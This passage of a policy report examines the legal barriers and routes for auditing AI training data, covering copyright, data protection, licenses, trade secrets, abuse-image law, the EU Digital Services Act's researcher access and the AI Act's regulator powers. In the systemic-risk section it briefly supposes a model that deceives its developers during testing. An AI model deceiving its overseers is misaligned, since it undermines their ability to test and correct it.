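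Courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had trained on. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, giving an auditor the model's weights could raise some of the same copyright problems as giving them the text.

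### The 2024 text-mining exemption

A separate US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, generally forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. The current ones took effect on October 28, 2024 and last for three years. One of them lets university researchers unlock e-books and other electronic texts to build a corpus for text mining. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets these conditions:

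1. The person who breaks the lock must be a researcher at a non-profit institution of higher education, or a student or IT employee acting at that researcher's direction. The only purpose must be text and data mining for scholarly research and teaching.
2. The institution must have lawfully acquired and own each copy, or hold a license with no time limit on access.
3. The people doing the work may view the texts only to conduct text-mining research or teaching.
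4. The institution must use effective security measures to prevent anyone from disseminating or downloading the works. These can be measures that all interested copyright owners and institutions have agreed on, or the ones the institution uses for its own highly confidential information. A copyright owner who reasonably believes their work is in the corpus, or a trade association representing them, can ask what the measures are, and the institution must answer a reasonable request.
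5. The institution may give access only to the people in the first condition and to researchers at other non-profit institutions of higher education. All access must be through secure connections with authenticated credentials, and solely for text-mining research or teaching.

The institution must also be accredited and offer a bachelor's degree or at least two years of study that count toward one. The exemption excludes computer programs and compilations made specifically for text mining. A parallel exemption covers films.

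The 2024 rule widened access to existing corpora. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the 2021 version let outside researchers use a corpus only if they were working on the same project as the people who had compiled it. They can now start new projects, and their institutions no longer need to own copies of the works. They can also view the texts as part of the research, where before they could do so only to verify their findings.

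One university can now hold a corpus while researchers at many others study it over a secure connection, which is a useful model for audits. But the exemption gives an auditor of a commercial model little direct help. Developers, audit firms and government institutes are not universities. An auditor invited by the developer has no lock to break, because the developer can open its own files. The exemption lifts only the ban on breaking locks, so the copying itself must still be lawful. Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining Report* (2024) concludes that researchers still face many of the same obstacles. In the same round, the Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

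### The United Kingdom and Japan

British law is stricter about passing copies on. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot remove this right. But a researcher who transfers the copy to anyone else infringes copyright unless the owner has authorized it. A British university could analyze a corpus and publish statistics about it, but could not rely on Section 29A to send the corpus to an auditor.

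Japanese copyright law is much more permissive. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows people to use a work in any way necessary for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The article applies to companies as well as universities, and besides copying, it can also cover giving a corpus to someone else to analyze. The developer would still have to deal with privacy, contracts and the criminal law.

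### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing, consulting and disclosing data, so an auditor who reads users' conversations on a screen in the developer's office is processing personal data, even if no copy leaves the building.

All processing needs a legal basis under Article 6. The developer needs one for disclosing the data, and an independent auditor needs one for examining it. A public university can often rely on a public-interest task that the law has given it. A private auditor would more likely rely on legitimate interests, which involves three tests:

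- The auditor must have a legitimate interest, such as finding out why a model encourages delusions.
- The processing must be necessary for that purpose.
- The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the auditor's interest.

Under the necessity test, checks that reveal less are easier to justify. If a search that returns only counts would answer the question, an auditor will struggle to justify reading the conversations. An auditor doesn't need a separate legal basis if it works as the developer's processor, handling the data under a contract and only on the developer's instructions, but this arrangement makes the auditor less independent.

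Article 9 of the GDPR adds a requirement for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Explicit consent would satisfy it, but nobody could collect consent from everyone whose illness is mentioned on the web. The exception for scientific research depends on EU or national law, so what is allowed can differ between countries. If an auditor outside the EU views the data remotely, that can also count as an international transfer, which has its own legal requirements.

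The GDPR also relaxes other rules for scientific research. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected. Researchers may store data for longer, and they need not notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. All of this depends on the safeguards required by Article 89, such as replacing names with codes. If researchers can do the work with data that no longer identifies anyone, they must. These provisions permit research but do not force developers to grant access, so a researcher who wants to compel it needs another law, such as the Digital Services Act.

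The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research, so it is uncertain which audits qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Wyber reports that research would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways. It would also have to aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and meet the ethical standards of its field, but it could serve a commercial interest too. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* adds that the proposal would automatically treat further use of personal data for research as compatible with the original purpose. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a common definition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

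Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether work on AI should count as scientific research. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can qualify, while others would exclude developing, training or optimizing AI. The two lead members have also proposed opposing definitions of scientific research. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. A university's independent audit could probably meet either definition, but an audit firm paid by the developer would have more trouble meeting Kaljurand's. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from November 2026, Science Europe asks lawmakers to include reproducibility research, which would help auditors who repeat a developer's analysis.

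None of these changes is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had not settled its own. The Council's position also rejects a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The narrower definition could have helped auditors, because a corpus with names replaced by codes might have fallen outside the GDPR for an auditor who could not identify anyone in it. Web text would still be hard to disguise, because pasting a sentence into a search engine will often reveal who wrote it.

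### Licenses and trade secrets

Developers hold some data under contract, such as the private datasets OpenAI gets from partners. A data license may let a developer train on the material but forbid showing it to third parties or even naming the supplier. The wording of the license then determines what an auditor may do.

The laws that protect text mining from contract terms apply to researchers who have lawful access to a work and want to mine it. They do not release a developer from a promise of confidentiality to a news archive. US copyright law has no such general protection, even for researchers. *Restricting Innovation* (Samberg and Hansen, 2024) argues that publishers' contracts make some research impossible by limiting the AI tools that scholars can use on books and articles.

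Unlike most other barriers, a license restriction can be lifted if the supplier consents. Developers could ask for a clause in every new license that lets named auditors from outside the company examine the data in confidence. For existing licenses, they would have to ask each supplier for consent. In the meantime, a developer's own staff could run an auditor's searches and report the results, if the license allows that kind of analysis.

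Trade secret law forbids others to acquire, use or disclose a developer's secrets without permission, but it does not stop the developer from sharing them. Trade secrecy is therefore often a reason for refusing access rather than a legal bar to granting it. The law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The proportions of different sources in a corpus and the rules for filtering them can qualify, even if every page in the corpus is public. Sharing this information carelessly can end its secrecy and with it the legal protection, but a confidentiality agreement with the auditor largely addresses that risk.

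Such an agreement can also give the developer power over what the auditor publishes. A developer that decides what is secret could suppress an embarrassing finding as well as a valuable recipe. Auditors should therefore agree in advance on what they may publish, such as a yes-or-no answer about a safety test or a percentage given as a broad range. EU law protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest, but a worrying pattern in training data may not count as misconduct or illegal activity. Some secrets in a corpus may belong to the developer's business customers, and the developer cannot waive secrecy on their behalf.

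### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because possessing it is usually a crime, even under a confidentiality agreement or in a secure room. In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal even if AI generated them, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images or access them with intent to view them, and has traditionally had no general exception for researchers. An auditor who suspects that a corpus contains abuse images should not open the files to check.

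In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to over five billion images. Thiel did not need to view the pictures, because hash-matching software flagged known abuse images and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm the matches. An audit of a closed corpus could divide the work in a similar way, with the developer running the software, a specialist body handling the matches and the auditor seeing only the totals.

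Few people can lawfully inspect the images themselves. They include the police and some organizations that work with them, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. British law also gives a defense to people who had a legitimate reason for possessing an image, but the accused has to prove that defense, so an auditor could not count on it in advance.

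In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized people a defense when they carry out "technology testing activities". The defense can cover making, possessing and sharing indecent images of children, as well as offenses involving extreme pornography and intimate images. The section does not itself authorize anyone. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees and create offenses for breaking the conditions. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

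This route suits tests of models better than inspections of data. The testing must aim to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. An authorized tester could therefore prompt an image generator to see whether it will produce abuse images. The two sections on the defense do not mention training data, but they cover activities "in connection with" testing. A tester might therefore argue that examining a generator's training images helps show whether it was adapted for abuse. A general search of a corpus would be harder to justify that way.

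### What each law forbids and allows

The entries below describe the general position, and an audit has to satisfy every row that applies to the data.

| Barrier | Forbidden without permission or an exception | Checks that can remain lawful |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright | Copying works, passing copies on, publishing the text | Mining by research organizations with lawful access, which may keep copies to verify results; mining by others where the owner has not opted out; in Germany, showing non-commercial researchers' copies to a limited circle or to people checking research quality |
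| US copyright | The same acts, unless they are fair use; breaking digital locks | Searches and counts that reveal little of the text; study of university corpora under the 2024 exemption |
| UK copyright | The same acts, including transferring a copy made for analysis | Non-commercial analysis by someone with lawful access; publishing statistics |
| Japanese copyright | Uses for enjoying the work, or that unreasonably harm its owner | Data analysis by universities or companies, and sharing copies for that purpose |
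| Data protection (GDPR) | Any processing without a legal basis, including viewing | Searches that return only counts; closer inspection where it is necessary and has a legal basis and safeguards |
| License terms | Whatever the contract rules out, often any disclosure to third parties | Searches by the developer's staff, if the license allows them; access with the supplier's consent |
| Trade secrets | Acquiring, using or disclosing the secret without the holder's permission | Access under a confidentiality agreement, with publishable results agreed in advance |
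| Law on child sexual abuse material | Making, possessing or sharing images, and often deliberately viewing them | Automated comparison with known images; inspection by the police or specialist bodies; in the UK, model tests by authorized testers once regulations provide the defense |

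## Does the EU's researcher access law reach AI training data?

The laws described above limit what a developer may share, but they rarely require it to share anything. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), however, requires the largest social networks, search engines, and other online services to give researchers data for studying the risks those services create. ChatGPT joined this group on August 31, 2026.

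No court or regulator has yet decided whether OpenAI's obligation extends to training data. The wording of the law could allow a narrow request about the data behind ChatGPT's search function, but a request for the whole training corpus would probably fail.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to request data. Under paragraph 12, they ask the company for data that anyone can see on its website or app, such as public posts. Under paragraph 4, they can get data that the company does not publish, but a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises online services under the DSA, must first approve their application. The coordinator then grants them the status of vetted researcher and sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for the data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the differences.

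| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible on the service | Non-public |
| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers affiliated with a research organization |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, plus judging how well the company reduces those risks |
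| Results | No duty to publish | The researcher must commit to publishing them free of charge |

On either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research needs.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that paragraph 12 gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Researchers could use this to study which websites ChatGPT cites. But a training corpus does not appear on the interface, so an auditor who wants to see any of it has to rely on paragraph 4.

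### What counts as a systemic risk

Both routes are open only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. Article 34 of the DSA groups these into four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and information, and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

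A safety researcher has to express a concern in these terms. A chatbot that encourages delusions threatens mental well-being, and one that repeats people's private details from its training data threatens privacy. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB), includes privacy among the risks that large services must manage. Instructions for making a virus could count as a public security risk. A model that deceives its developers during testing is harder to describe in these terms, unless the researcher can show how the deception might harm people in the EU.

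The risk must also come from the service's design, how it works or how people use it. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for dangers from the most capable general-purpose AI models, so a systemic risk under one law is not automatically one under the other.

### From application to data

The procedure for accessing non-public data opened in late October 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the detailed rules. For example, a researcher at a Dutch university might want data from a company whose EU base is in Ireland.

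1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch coordinator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. The application describes the data, the reasons the research needs it, the funding, the security risks and the planned safeguards. If the data is personal, the application must also give a legal basis under the GDPR.
2. The Dutch coordinator can make an initial assessment, but the Irish coordinator decides. It checks each applicant's affiliation, declaration of independence and commitment to publish. It may consult outside experts and data protection authorities.
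3. Within 80 working days of the application, the Irish coordinator must either send the company a reasoned request or tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date.
4. The reasoned request fixes when access begins and ends and how it will work. The company might transmit the data to the researcher, or the coordinator might require a data enclave run by the company or a third party. The coordinator publishes an overview of the request on the portal.
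5. The company has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue that it has no access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
6. A company that disagrees with this decision has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator can decline. The two sides then have 20 working days to choose a mediator and start, and at most 40 more to reach an agreement. The company pays. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

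If every stage took the full time allowed, the process would last about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or lawsuits. Either side can go to court before, during or after the mediation. A company that breaks the DSA's rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Some of the detailed rules would help in an audit of training data. The operator of an enclave must give researchers enough computing power for their project. The company must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. For training data, a changelog might show which version of a dataset went into which version of a model. The company cannot forbid standard analysis tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the reasoned request allows it.

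### The designation of ChatGPT

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive that label, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function. Many more people use ChatGPT without searching the web.

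The new duties have not yet begun. The companies have four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect the duties to start in January, as does the law firm Pinsent Masons in *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The trade publication PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026 in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Four months from August 31 ends at the turn of the year, so the two dates differ by a few days at most.

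OpenAI reports under the DSA through an Irish company, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would probably decide on requests for its data. A researcher who applied in the first week of January might not get a decision until about the end of April.

### Whether "data" includes training data

The DSA does not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit this by treating the word as if it meant only ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymized numbers. But the missing definition also helps auditors, because Article 40 does not exclude training data. Access under paragraph 4 depends on whether the research would help people understand a systemic risk or judge what the company is doing about it.

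Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", including algorithmic ones. ChatGPT's search function uses a language model to write its answers, so there is a good argument that the model is a related system and that its training data helps to explain the risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, argue that a model's design, "from training data to output ranking", directly affects the information that reaches users. Article 34 also requires companies to consider their data practices when they assess risks.

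Recital 96 of the DSA lists training data among the things that a coordinator or the Commission may demand when checking whether a company follows the law. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no rights by themselves. OpenAI could argue that lawmakers mentioned training data only for regulators, not for researchers. Still, the recital makes it hard to claim that training data is not "data" at all.

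Recital 13 of the delegated regulation gives its own examples of data that researchers might request, which are users' engagement histories, data used to personalize recommendations, data on ad targeting, results of tests on new features, and information about content moderation systems. Training data is not on the list, but the European Commission calls these "current examples" and expects the data that researchers need to change over time. Some of the examples also resemble training data. Data used to personalize recommendations, for instance, is not very different from data that teaches a model which websites to recommend.

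OpenAI's best counterargument may be that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation. On this view, the examples used to train the model to comfort a lonely user are unrelated to the designated service. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, and they leave open whether ChatGPT's chat function counts as a related system.

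OpenAI could also ask for an amendment. If it argued that its Irish company does not hold the corpus, the coordinator would have to examine whether that was true and permanent. OpenAI might also object that the data contains trade secrets, or that people who saw the tuning data could learn to manipulate which websites ChatGPT cites. Recital 21 of the delegated regulation weakens the trade secret argument because it treats commercial concerns as a reason to change how researchers get access, for example by adding security, not as an automatic reason to refuse. For both trade secrets and manipulation, the coordinator must consider how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it, so a well-run enclave would address much of the objection.

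The necessity test is harder to meet for pretraining data than for fine-tuning data. A researcher studying how ChatGPT cites news would struggle to explain why the project needs more than ten trillion tokens, most of them unrelated to news or search. The coordinator must also ask whether the researcher could get the data elsewhere, and OpenAI could point out that Common Crawl, one of its sources, is public. A few thousand fine-tuning examples would be much easier to justify, because they are not available elsewhere and can relate directly to how search works.

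### What a reasoned request does about privacy and copyright

A reasoned request removes the company's main legal obstacle to disclosing personal data. The European Commission treats Article 40 as creating a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI would have a legal basis for disclosing any personal data the request specified, including sensitive data. The researchers would still need their own legal basis.

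The delegated regulation has no matching provision for copyright, and Article 2 of the DSA leaves EU copyright law unchanged. If OpenAI sent a vetted researcher a million news articles, it would be copying and distributing other people's work. The coordinator's request would not count as the owners' permission or as a copyright exception. An older EU directive lets member states permit uses that ensure the proper performance of administrative proceedings, and someone might argue that a reasoned request qualifies. But this would depend on national law, and a cautious lawyer would not rely on it to hand over a corpus.

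The rules on who can apply reduce the copyright problem. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organization as defined in Directive 2019/790, and that directive's text-mining exception lets such organizations mine works they can lawfully access. A reasoned request arguably provides lawful access, although this argument is untested and would be weaker for pirated books.

The exception protects the university when it copies the works, but does not protect the company when it sends them to the university. The coordinator could reduce this difficulty by requiring an enclave on the company's own servers, so that the company would not have to send the text to anyone.

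The directive's definition of a research organization also excludes most commercial audit firms. Journalists would not normally qualify either, but a non-profit AI safety institute could if research is its main purpose and it meets the directive's other conditions. Applicants must declare that they are independent from commercial interests relevant to the project, which would be difficult for an academic who consults for OpenAI or one of its competitors.

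Researchers do not have to be based in the EU, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on the September 2026 conference where Weller spoke. Applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks, and security that meets the ISO 27001 and 27002 standards. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each, so a university that wanted to compare ChatGPT's tuning data with Google's would have to apply twice.

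### The record so far

Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened to one of the earliest applications for non-public data. They and a third colleague applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok, after hidden influencer marketing appeared to help some candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that were hard to collect, as well as non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

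Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026. It found that the team had failed five of the seven criteria:

- proof that they qualified as vetted researchers
- independence from commercial interests
- security and confidentiality
- the need for the data and for the time frames requested
- how they would publish the results while protecting personal data

Some of these failures had little to do with the research. All three applicants worked full time at Dutch universities but could not prove it, because their documents were not in English or Irish. Coimisiún na Meán considers only documents in those languages, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application much as they would a research grant. They now advise treating it as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff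 from the start.

Other applicants had not done better by the fall. Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Around June, the law firm Matheson reported in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to request data. In September, Weller told the conference that coordinators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants and had approved nobody. No company is known to have received a reasoned request, so it is impossible to judge how companies will respond to one.

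Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is a bottleneck for researchers' data access requests. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) records that, at the time of the survey, the regulator decided requests for 15 of the 25 designated services. Requests about ChatGPT would join the same queue.

The closest precedent for a request to OpenAI comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin. In the first week of the new procedure, it asked for data about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It asked for traffic data, not training data. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary, because it fears that news sites will lose the visitors they depend on. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announces only a request, sent to the German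 coordinator, and Weller's account suggests that nobody had approved it by September, although Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the organization is already using its vetted-researcher access.

Researchers have had more success with public data. The DSA40 Collaboratory, a project of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, tracks applications that researchers report to it. Of 46 applications, 20 had succeeded and 14 had failed, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Because companies made these decisions, they concern paragraph 12 and don't indicate an applicant's chances under paragraph 4. The project's coordinator, L. K. Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher, since the tracker relies on voluntary reports. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), based on 180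 survey responses and 19 interviews, found that most people who had applied for public data had been rejected or received no answer.

Enforcement has also concentrated on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data that October, and AliExpress had made binding commitments in June. These cases show that the Commission will act when a company blocks researchers, but it has had no occasion to punish a company for defying a reasoned request.

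Even approved researchers may receive incomplete data. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* describes an experiment on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. The researchers used test accounts to record every post the apps delivered, and looked for the same posts through the companies' official research tools. The tools restricted which posts they could find and left out some of the accompanying information. The researchers could detect these gaps by comparing the results with their own record, but an auditor of a secret training corpus would have no such record.

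### A request about how ChatGPT chooses sources

A first request to OpenAI would have the best chance of success if it was closely related to search. For example, a university team might find that ChatGPT rarely cites local news sites when people ask questions in Danish, Irish or Lithuanian, and often cites large English-language publishers instead. If millions of people get their news this way, local outlets could lose readers. This kind of harm falls under Article 34, which covers risks to freedom of expression and information, including the freedom and pluralism of the media.

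The team suspects a data-level cause. OpenAI may have tuned the model on comparisons in which a human rater or another model judged which of two sources was better, and these judgments may have favored the large publishers. The team does not know what records OpenAI keeps, so it describes the data by its function and asks for the nearest equivalent if OpenAI uses a different method. It could request:

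- a random sample of 5,000 comparisons in each of the three languages and in English, with the topic of the question, the web addresses of the sources and the preferred choice
- the instructions that OpenAI gave to the raters, or the scoring rules for an automated grader
- a log of which version of the comparison data went into each version of ChatGPT that people in the EU used over a six-month period
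- the results of any tests that compared ChatGPT's citations before and after the tuning

The application must explain why public data is not enough. The team could collect thousands of ChatGPT's answers itself and count the citations, but that would not reveal the cause. ChatGPT might cite few local sites because of its tuning, because its search index contains few of them, or because the sites block OpenAI's crawler.

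The sample size needs a justification too. With 5,000 comparisons in a language, the team could estimate the share that favored a large publisher to within about 1.4 percentage points, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) ≈ 0.014

A sample of 500 would give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which could hide a modest bias. The full dataset would add little precision but would expose far more of OpenAI's work.

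The request avoids most of the legal barriers by limiting the data it covers. It includes the web addresses of articles but not their text, so it involves little copyrighted material. It also includes only the topic of each question, because real users may have written the questions and included private details. The team would still assess the privacy risks, since a topic and a list of websites might occasionally identify someone. To protect trade secrets, the team could propose working in an enclave and publishing only percentages.

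OpenAI might object that it tuned the whole model and has no separate data for search. The team could then narrow the request to comparisons involving web sources. If OpenAI said that the rating instructions would help people manipulate its results, the coordinator could let the team read them in the enclave but not quote them in publications.

If the request succeeded, the sample would support a composition claim about the comparisons, such as that raters preferred the English-language source in 70% of cases. The log would help with the identity claim, although the team would be relying on OpenAI's own records. The before-and-after tests could show whether the tuning as a whole changed ChatGPT's citations, but not which comparisons were responsible. Identifying those would require OpenAI to retrain the model without the suspect comparisons, and researchers could not compel it to do so because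 Article 40 only gives them a right to data.

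## What training data can regulators and their appointed experts demand?

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over training data than the Digital Services Act gives researchers. For some AI systems, regulators can demand the data sets themselves. Outside researchers have no such right under the AI Act and can benefit from these powers only if a regulator appoints them.

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many tasks. ChatGPT is an AI system, a product built on such models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. It shares supervision of systems with national regulators called market surveillance authorities.

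| Provision | Applies to | Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | General-purpose models | Everyone | A summary of the training content |
| Article 91 | General-purpose models | The AI Office | Technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | General-purpose models | The AI Office and experts appointed to help it | The model, including source code |
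| Article 74(12) | High-risk systems | Market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the AI Office | The training, validation and testing data sets |

### Public summaries and documentation

Article 53 requires developers to publish the summaries described earlier, and the start of enforcement seems to have led more of them to do so. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found at least one from each. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2, 2025.

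The list of scraped websites, which developers have so far left out of their summaries, would be the most useful part for an auditor. According to the European Commission, a large developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. An auditor could use the list to confirm that a developer had scraped a particular forum, but not that any given post had remained after filtering and been used to train the model.

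It is unclear how closely anyone will check the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the Commission will not audit the underlying content, although it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Office's online complaint form does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, so a researcher who found a false statement in a summary would have to contact the Office another way.

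Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must describe the training data's type, origin and main characteristics, and how the developer selected and filtered it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish summaries of their training data.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. It could ask OpenAI which versions of Common Crawl it used, or how much of its fine-tuning data came from older models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could also ask how well a filter removed instructions for making viruses. Article 91 doesn't limit "information" to descriptions, so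 a request could arguably include a sample of the data. A request for the whole corpus would be hard to justify, as it would be under the Digital Services Act.

False answers can lead to a fine, but the Commission would need a way to detect them. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) argue in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* that documentation of data filtering has this problem because it relies on trust, with technical checks only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

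### Does access to a model include its data?

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another.

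The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Each time the Commission requests access, it must specify what it wants and by when. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and Article 2 gives examples:

- use of the model through an API, or from inside the company
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
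- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging, so that the developer cannot watch how the experts test the model.

Training data is not on the list, but the Commission could reasonably argue that it can demand the data anyway. The list is open-ended, and access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Some employees can presumably open the corpus. Article 2 also requires developers to provide every element of the model needed for the evaluation. Evaluators trying to explain a dangerous behavior may need the training data, just as Anthropic's researchers needed it to find out why Claude was answering English prompts in Russian.

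The argument against is stronger. Article 92 provides access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a corpus is material that the developer used to make the model, not part of it. An implementing regulation can add detail to a law but cannot extend it. Lawmakers also named training data explicitly in Article 74(12), which suggests that they would have named it in Article 92 if they had meant to include it. On this reading, the phrase about employees concerns how deeply an expert may inspect the model and doesn't give access to everything else on the company's servers.

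The Commission might get around this problem by using both articles. It could request a sample of the data under Article 91 and the model's weights under Article 92, then have an expert use data attribution to rank the sampled examples by their likely influence on a behavior. The expert could still miss a cause outside the sample. This combination appears to be untested.

The AI Office has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, and it prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice". If those fail, the Office can compel access, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Office may not have enough staff to do this often. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026)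 describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Full access for high-risk systems

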